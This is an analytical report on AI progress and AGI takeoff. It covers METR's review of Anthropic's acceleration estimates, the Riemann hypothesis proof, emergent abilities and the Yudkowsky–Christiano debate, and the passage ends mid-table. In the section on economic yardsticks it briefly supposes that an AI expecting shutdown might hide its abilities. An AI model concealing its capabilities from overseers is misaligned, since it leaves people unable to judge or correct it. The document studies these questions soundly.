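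Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress. That analysis could settle some of these questions if it reported how much headcount and experimental computing power had grown, which would not reveal any training method.

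Anthropic's earlier public account had been too cautious. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the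 company's early warning threshold.

It is unclear whether Anthropic benefited from appearing to make fast progress. The company was about to go public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and a company that appears to move too fast invites regulation.

### The objections of Naam and Salvaggio

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the best-known sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on 27 September, before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further step of progress takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could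 be the next to do so.

METR's result suggests that Naam underestimates the feedback, though it doesn't refute his conclusion. He puts the strength of the loop at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. A loop of strength *g* eventually multiplies outside progress by 1/(1 − *g*), so his figures imply that AI makes progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's guesses imply about 1.6 times, which corresponds to a strength of nearly 0.4. That is well below the threshold, and below the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from staff's reports of a fourfold gain. But the formula assumes that the feedback has taken full effect. The newest models had not had time for that, so the loop could be stronger.

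Naam's point about maintaining the pace could also mean that AI is contributing more than the speed-up shows. If ideas are getting harder to find, Anthropic's progress would have slowed without AI, and some of AI's help would have gone into preventing that slowdown.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to what the benchmarks measure. He points out that most of them have answers a program can check, and that companies train models by rewarding such answers. He accepts that the resulting gains in mathematics and coding are real, but denies that they show progress in the other abilities a model would need to improve itself, such as choosing a research question or abandoning an approach that has failed. He cites the agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected.

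METR largely agrees about the benchmarks, since it limits its claim to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR lists this limit as one reason the speed-up may be overstated. METR also says the speed-up could be understated, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. Nobody has a comparable index for messy work, so AI could be improving twice as fast at tasks companies can grade automatically and no faster at anything else.

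Salvaggio also compares a self-improving AI to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of music. He thinks copies of one model, left to train their successor, would keep repeating the same ideas. This may be a problem for fully automated research, but at Anthropic in October 2026, people still chose the research directions and AI mostly assisted them.

### Which of the four curves fits?

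A year at double the old rate shows that progress has accelerated, but not that the rate will keep rising. If Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models are right, a one-off jump is now the least likely of the four curves. A lasting increase in the rate fits well and could come from a new training method, feedback below the threshold, or both. A rise that later fades would look the same so far.

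There are some hints that progress is still accelerating. Successive estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 as newer models entered the data, staff reported larger gains from each new model, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. But three estimates from overlapping data are weak evidence of a trend. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This depends on the pace continuing to rise, which a single speed-up can't establish.

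The next year should be more informative. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points again, the faster rate has lasted but has not risen. A gain of about 55 would mean the rate had nearly doubled again. A fall back towards 15 would suggest the speedup was temporary, but the benchmarks could also be the cause. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so Anthropic would need harder tests before anyone could treat a slower rise in the index as slower progress.

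## Would gains in AI research spread to everything people can do?

A cascade in coding and AI research would be human-general only if it also made AI better at work like nursing, teaching and mending a roof. Skills carry over somewhat between fields, but nobody has measured how far gains in AI research would carry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a major success for AI, but it didn't show how far such gains would spread, because a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof.

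### How the gains might spread

Gains might spread without anyone intending it. A model that practises long chains of reasoning in mathematics may learn to keep track of its assumptions and to go back when a plan fails. Those habits would also help with a legal argument or a diagnosis.

A company could also use AI that does research to improve its models' weak fields one by one. If its models gave teachers bad advice, it could have AI design the practice tasks, the marking scheme and the training method to fix that. Research skill, unlike chess skill, can be applied to any weakness, including poor memory or a robot's clumsy hands. An AI that is much better at some things than others might eventually become general this way.

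Gains in AI research could take a long time to spread to everything people can do, because researchers have to find out whether each attempt worked. Suppose a good method takes 20 rounds of trial and error, each building on the last. If each round takes a minute, as it might for a short computer program, the work takes 20 minutes. For a teaching method that needs a four-month school term per round, it takes nearly seven years, however clever the researcher is. Testing on simulated pupils would be faster, but someone would first have to check that they learn like real ones.

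### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. To measure how strong this pattern is, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put the columns on one scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation. This sum, the first principal component, is a common estimate of the factor that the benchmarks share.

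The share of variation it explains is its variance divided by the number of benchmarks. If there are *n* benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ (rho), the share is

(1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) / *n*

With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4, or 85%. With no correlation it would still be 25%, since each benchmark accounts for a quarter of the total.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores on public leaderboards. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained about 80% and three explained about 97%. The third mostly reflected programming, so even in these data a model could be better at code than its general level would suggest.

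A strong common factor doesn't prove that a gain in one field causes gains in the others. Suppose a company buys new training examples in mathematics, law and nursing every year, and its models get these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 2024 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 2025 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 2026 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

The columns are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all of the variation. But if the company stopped buying nursing examples, its models might stop improving at nursing, however good they became at mathematics.

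Test scores also have a real common cause, because larger models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things. Ilić found a moderate correlation (0.49) between a model's size and its score on the common factor. The best argument that gains in AI research would spread is that they could make training more efficient, which would be like having more chips and should improve everything that more chips improve. But this only applies to abilities that the training data cover. The benchmarks in these analyses consisted of written questions and short programs, so they can't show whether a model that improves at those also gets better at calming a frightened patient.

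Both analyses also predate reasoning models, whose training on problems with checkable answers could weaken the link between progress in different fields. Astra's results suggest the link can be weak, since it improved greatly on the puzzle games but not at all on Artificial Analysis' broad index.

### Why gains may stay in mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning needs a score that developers can trust. A program can check a proof or run code millions of times at little cost, but nobody can check advice to a grieving widow that way. A company can ask people or another AI to rate the advice, but the model may learn to please the raters instead of helping the widow. Companies therefore have good reason to train hardest where checking is easy, so we should expect a jagged profile of abilities.

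Even within programming, passing an automatic check is easier than doing the job. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR examined was ready to use as it stood. The work had problems the tests didn't cover, such as missing documentation and poor formatting.

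Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, rated METR's longer tasks for "messiness", which includes things like whether the situation changes while the model works and whether one mistake can ruin everything. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they were improving at about the same rate on both. This counts against the idea that progress on messy work has stalled, though even the messiest tasks in the set were tidier than most people's jobs. Both studies used models that are now old, and METR limited its 2026 finding about Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

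A system that learned well on the job would need less training in each field beforehand. Astra showed that a model can learn the rules of a new game within one long session by keeping notes. Making that learning last beyond the session is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write its own study material from a passage and update its parameters with it. The share of questions about the passage that it could answer from memory rose from 33% to 47%. But the model forgot earlier passages as it studied more, and a system learning on the job would need to retain its earlier training.

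Robotics provides a rare direct measurement of whether gains in one area of AI spread to another. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2, a robot controller, from a model that had learned from text and images on the web. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had no such training. It could follow instructions about objects that no robot had handled in its training data. But its developers reported that the web data taught it no new movements, which still had to come from robot data.

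### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below any given size is always close to the number mathematicians expect.

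Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct.

The checkers had to rule out several kinds of failure. Code can prove a slightly different theorem from the intended one, so two independent tools confirmed that this theorem matched the definition already in Mathlib. Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the logic, could have a bug, so the checkers also used programs that other people had written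 in other languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two such programs are unlikely to share a bug. The checkers ran these programs on an export that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describes a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who coordinated much of the work. On 22 November, the repeat check of the full export with Lean's standard kernel and an end-to-end check were still running, but the finished checks had found no errors. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Sutherland's log covers that result, but the joint statement certifies only the proof of the original hypothesis.

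Mathematicians therefore have very good evidence that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a readable account by early December, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Fields medalist James Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof. According to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026), one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would make it over 200 times shorter and much easier to study.

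It is less clear how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge says he guided the work for months and found the promising combination of ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The computer checks can't confirm Alpöge's account, because they test the proof and not how it was found.

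### What the proof implies about other fields

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but doubts that the method will work elsewhere. Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, which at least hundreds of people built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax.

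Marcus's point about checking is strong. His argument that a real AGI wouldn't have needed Alpöge's guidance is weaker, because an AI could be as general as a person and still be unable to do alone what no person had done in 167 years. He also compares the proof with Deep Blue's victory at chess, but Claude models, unlike Deep Blue, can write software and answer questions about almost any subject.

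Yudkowsky drew the more alarming conclusion that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yudkowsky and Marcus largely agree about where such methods work but disagree about how much that matters. If Yudkowsky is right, advances in AI research could produce further advances while work that is hard to test lagged far behind. That would be dangerous, but it would not be a human-general cascade.

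Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers two possibilities. Solving the problem may resemble the mathematical work that makes AI models more capable, in which case progress could speed up. Or AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Musk and LeCun

Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, replied to a joke about the proof on 22 November by writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say in the post which model had reached this level or give any specific evidence. His claim goes beyond AGI, and a proof better than any mathematician could produce would justify it for part of mathematics at most.

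Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the same day in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces. He pointed out that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

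One reply was that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection to the 20-hour figure, since a learner driver already knows how objects move and what a child near a road might do. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours. If LeCun's figure of billions of hours is right, the machines have had at least ten thousand times as much data, and the teenager still learns far more from each hour.

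Another user replied that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers. There is some evidence for this. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. The cars only drive in places Waymo has prepared for, so they don't meet the level-5 standard, though few human drivers could cope with every road in all weather either. However, the reply gives Musk little support, because Waymo's cars run on software that engineers built for driving. Their safety record doesn't show that a model that can prove theorems can also drive.

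A third user said LeCun sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Critics have often mistaken a temporary weakness for a permanent one. But fixing the counting error is weak evidence about how soon developers will get a robot to tidy an unfamiliar bedroom, because that requires data that nobody can download.

LeCun's examples show that AI could not do everything a person can in November 2026. They are less useful for predicting whether a cascade would spread, because they show what AI could do at the time, not how fast it was improving. If household robots had begun to improve twice as fast when AI research did, that would be good evidence of spread, even if the robots were still worse than an eight-year-old.

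### A test of transfer

Researchers could tell the two cases apart by choosing some fields before training begins and checking whether AI gets better at them without targeted training. These might include planning a wedding, mediating a quarrel between neighbours, teaching a slow reader, and controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. "No targeted training" would mean the company bought no examples, built no practice tasks and paid no graders for these fields. An outside auditor would have to check the training records, since the company would have a motive to cheat.

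The fairest comparison would use two copies of one model, with the company giving only one of them extra training on mathematics, code and AI research. Judges who didn't know which copy was which would then score both on the chosen fields. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the extra training, because the copies are otherwise identical. If the trained copy gained 30 points in mathematics and 15 in the other fields, half the gain would have spread. If it gained nothing outside mathematics and code, Marcus would be right about that kind of training.

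Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained one mid-sized model on mathematics alone. Its gains spread fairly well to other kinds of task when it learned by reinforcement learning, but it often lost general abilities when it learned by copying worked solutions.

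This is encouraging evidence for spread, because companies now train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning. But the other tasks included coding and science questions, which are close to mathematics, and none was as messy as mediating a quarrel. No company appears to have published such a test on a leading model, with distant fields chosen in advance and an outsider checking the training data.

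The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that gains spread without targeted training, because AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics. Yudkowsky is right, though, that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

A company could also fail the transfer test and still reach every field by having AI researchers work on each one. Observers would need to record how long each new field took, and how much human help and new data it required. If the tenth field took as long as the first, AI might still become general, but only as fast as the company could work through the remaining fields.

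## Would the change be sudden enough to recognise?

AI could become as general as a person without anyone being able to say when it happened. Whether people would notice depends partly on what changes suddenly. The ability itself can jump, but a test score can also jump while the ability behind it improves steadily, and the effects on the world can arrive all at once after years of steady progress. Researchers have reported many jumps in scores, but much of the suddenness came from how they marked the answers.

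### Jumps in test scores

The argument about sudden abilities began with models that are now very old. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't have been predicted by extending the smaller models' trend. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the model's design might be the cause, but Google's larger PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

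If AGI arrived like this, tests of weaker models would give no warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave a less mysterious explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *L* steps right with probability *p*^*L*. The middle column below applies this to a 50-step task.

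| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.93 | 2.7% | 10 |
| 0.96 | 13% | 17 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the model goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more than half the time. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. Someone who gave the first model 100 such tasks would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

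Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, scores for the same answers rose smoothly as the models grew. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that such rules could hide steady gains.

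Such a jump can still matter. A client who orders a 50-step job wants all of it to work, so a model that succeeds 61% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 13% of the time. But anyone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted the change.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to calculate that the longest task a model can complete at a success rate of *s* has length ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), which gives the last column of the table. When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tasks barely move, so a steep rise in time horizons doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying ability has jumped.

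The formula is only a rough guide, because real models' mistakes aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

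### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Later researchers found jumps that all-or-nothing marking can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer at many points during training. This probability can rise gradually, but on two sets of exam questions it began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

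*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to set up their training. When the models had to add longer numbers than they had practised on, their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. So a researcher who trains only one model of each size might also be misled, seeing a jump at some size only because that model happened to land in the better cluster.

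*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticises one of the statistics that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. The statistic divides the whole range of scores by a typical difference between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the typical difference is 10, so the result is 8.5. That was too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

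Some jumps come from how tests are marked, and others seem to be real, at least in small models. How often large jumps will happen in the best models is much less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. In one of its examples, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A model can therefore have an ability for some time before anyone learns how to use it, as Astra's results with and without the provider adapter also suggest. An observer would date the jump to the discovery of the method, even if training had produced the ability months earlier.

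### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps in ability

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about whether AI's abilities would jump as it approached and passed human level. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Christiano argued that people who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. Companies have strong reasons to build the worse version if it is useful, so he expected few large jumps. He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. On this view, weaker systems would change the world a great deal before AGI arrived.

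Yudkowsky thought the most important inventions either work or don't. He argued that the Wright brothers did not succeed by putting larger wings on a failed aeroplane. He also noted that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so it could have missed easy improvements. Companies do try to make AI useful, he argued, so they would find such improvements early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that were good at chipping stone and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for physics. He saw no good reason to assume that companies would reach similar generality in small steps.

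Christiano's reply considerably weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, since AI companies test their models on the abilities they hope to sell. The reply doesn't rule out a jump, because a company can only make improvements its researchers have thought of.

Yudkowsky also returned to the reactor comparison, in which a tiny change in *k* around 1 has an enormous effect. The example shows that small improvements can have large effects. But feedback also speeds up progress below the threshold, eventually tenfold at a strength of 0.9. If the strength rose slowly, a company would see its progress quicken well before the loop could sustain itself. It would get little warning if one generation of models raised the strength from 0.4 to above 1. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace while people still directed the research. This fits Christiano's picture so far, but Yudkowsky's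 picture also allows for steady growth until the jump.

Both men used history as evidence, but history contains examples for either side, and it is hard to draw conclusions from them. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) followed 29 measures of the performance of electronic components, such as memory speed. It counted a year as a substantial advance if the best products improved by more than about 26%. In 78% of cases, the advance lasted only one year. Sudden progress followed by rest could produce this result, but we would expect the same percentage if such years occurred at random 22% of the time.

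Yudkowsky's most practical objection was that a smooth trend doesn't help unless we know where on it the important changes will happen. Language models had become steadily better at predicting text, but nobody could have said in advance at what score they would become useful for programming. Christiano offered to make forecasts about any measure Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs and revenue. If Yudkowsky couldn't name one, Christiano doubted there was anything his own view could be wrong about.

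### The forecasts about the mathematical olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for events in the next few years that they would predict differently, but found few because both expected fairly steady growth for the time being. Yudkowsky suggested some that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano did not expect that to happen before people had already faced the dangers of advanced AI.

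Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils, for their bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

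In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the IMO gold-medal standard. According to its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as the human contestants, and no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday (*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). A betting market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's question then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

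Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should therefore have moved to two-to-one odds, or a 67% probability, that Yudkowsky was right. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

That seems a large change for one contest, and Christiano gave reasons for caution. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was no trend to extend and little competition to fill the gaps. Neither man had studied the question closely. An AI had also reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the golds, which looks more like fast progress than a leap from nothing. Even Yudkowsky thought gold was unlikely, so the result is better evidence that both men underestimated the speed of AI progress than that abilities appear suddenly.

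### Would the world economy show it?

In 2018 Christiano also proposed a yardstick for sudden effects. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast. World output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, far above any worldwide rate in modern times. AI Impacts contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

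The yardstick has the advantage that both sides can understand it and statisticians can check it. But, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could develop gradually and still fail the test. Suppose AI accounts for one thousandth of the world economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%:

| Year | AI's output | Everything else | Growth in total output |
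|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | |
| 1 | 5 | 1,029 | 3% |
| 2 | 25 | 1,060 | 5% |
| 3 | 125 | 1,092 | 12% |
| 4 | 625 | 1,124 | 44% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1,158 | 145% |

Output rises by only 75% over the first four years, then more than doubles in year 5. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though AI grows by the same factor every year. Anyone watching only total output would notice very little in the first two years.

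Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect that economic output might not reflect AI progress until late. Regulators could keep useful systems off the market for years. He has said, seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide its abilities. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* similarly argues that AI could do irreversible damage before growth speeds up.

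The yardstick helps state a disagreement precisely, but it would be a poor way to recognise AGI. Even a slow takeoff meets the condition only after four years of extraordinary growth, and by then almost everyone would have noticed that something had changed.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that there would be no sudden change to recognise. They expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate effect. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and affected the war at once.

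Their main reason is that technologies change an economy only as people adopt them. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments had to write rules. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged under 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think OpenAI's 2018 definition describes the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test can settle that. They conclude that we could only tell in retrospect that a system had been AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards, according to the Chinese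 news site Huxiu.

The argument about adoption is convincing for hospitals, schools and most businesses, but much weaker for AI research. A company that trains a better model can start using it to develop the next one the same day, without persuading a customer, retraining a profession or waiting for a regulator. It can do this with models that outsiders don't know exist. If a cascade began this way, the economy might look normal for some time while progress inside the company sped up.

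Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this reply. They expect limits on computing power, money and real-world data to constrain AI research, and they doubt that researchers would always pursue the right ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement might bring some discontinuities. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and they think a definition of AGI can't provide that warning. Some harmful uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, also need little adoption because they can affect people who don't use the software.

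### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

Even if the evidence became strong, people might hesitate to act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky discusses an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. A student who was alone reacted 75% of the time, but students were less likely to react when the people around them stayed calm. He thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish.

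A fire alarm removes that fear. In a passage reproduced in *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky observes that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argues that no event would do this for AGI, and that people waiting for one before they take the subject seriously would wait too long.

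The record up to 2025 fits his prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people once expected to signal that AGI was near, and says AI has achieved them without causing general alarm. It gives an olympiad gold medal as an example of what could serve as an alarm if people agreed on it beforehand. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then reached that standard, but there was still no agreement.

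But people may have ignored some of these events for good reasons. AGI did not follow soon after Deep Blue's victory, so those who didn't see it as a sign of imminent AGI were right. The comparison with the smoke-filled room applies only to events that were good evidence of AGI, and it is hard to say which those were.

By 2026, people could say that AGI was near, or here, without being treated as cranks, and Chen and colleagues, Brockman and Huang had all made such claims. No single event had given everyone permission to speak, which supports one part of Yudkowsky's argument, but embarrassment was evidently no longer stopping people, which counts against another. Some of those making the claims also stood to profit, so speaking took less courage than leaving a room while everyone else stays seated.

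Common knowledge did not follow, however. ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI. Huxiu notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before Brockman welcomed the "AGI era". When Musk announced superintelligence in November, LeCun contradicted him the same day. Someone with no opinion who looked to the experts would have found that they disagreed.

A survey could test Yudkowsky's claim more directly than a collection of quotations can. It would ask people every few months whether they think AGI is near and what share of other people they think would agree. If an event worked as a fire alarm, both the share saying yes and the average estimate of how many others agree would rise sharply after it. If only the first rose, many people would have changed their minds while still thinking they were in the minority.

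## How can criteria be fixed in advance, and who should judge?

A criterion for AGI, or for a cascade of capability gains, is useful only if it is written down before the results come in and leaves judges little to interpret. Several people and companies have tried to write such criteria, but most depend on a vague word, a test that nobody runs, or a judge who benefits from a particular answer. The clearest example of the difficulty is Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In 2026 the evidence put the company almost exactly at the threshold, and people who accepted the same evidence disagreed about whether the company had crossed it.

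### What a usable criterion needs

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework called DAF-AGI for grading definitions of AGI. The grades don't measure whether a definition is true. They measure how well it would let independent, competent judges decide whether a given system had met it. Each definition gets a grade of low, partial or high on five points:

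- **Operational conditions.** Competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, and a system could fail it.
- **Generality.** The definition requires breadth, and its authors fix the range of fields beforehand, so nobody can choose the fields after seeing what a system is good at.
- **Autonomy.** The definition makes clear whether the system has to set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but without one, judges can't tell whether work done on request counts.
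- **Comparison group.** The median adult, the well-educated adult, the specialist and all of humanity together set very different standards.
- **Stability.** People may revise the definition, but they have to record each change and apply it only to later results.

Aguilera Briones adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The audit produces no grade, because an author's profiting from a definition doesn't make it false. Aguilera Briones also gives no total score, since good technical grades could then hide a judge's bias.

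These are the grades for two well-known definitions:

| | AI that outperforms people at cognitive tasks | OpenAI's 2018 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Operational conditions | partial | partial |
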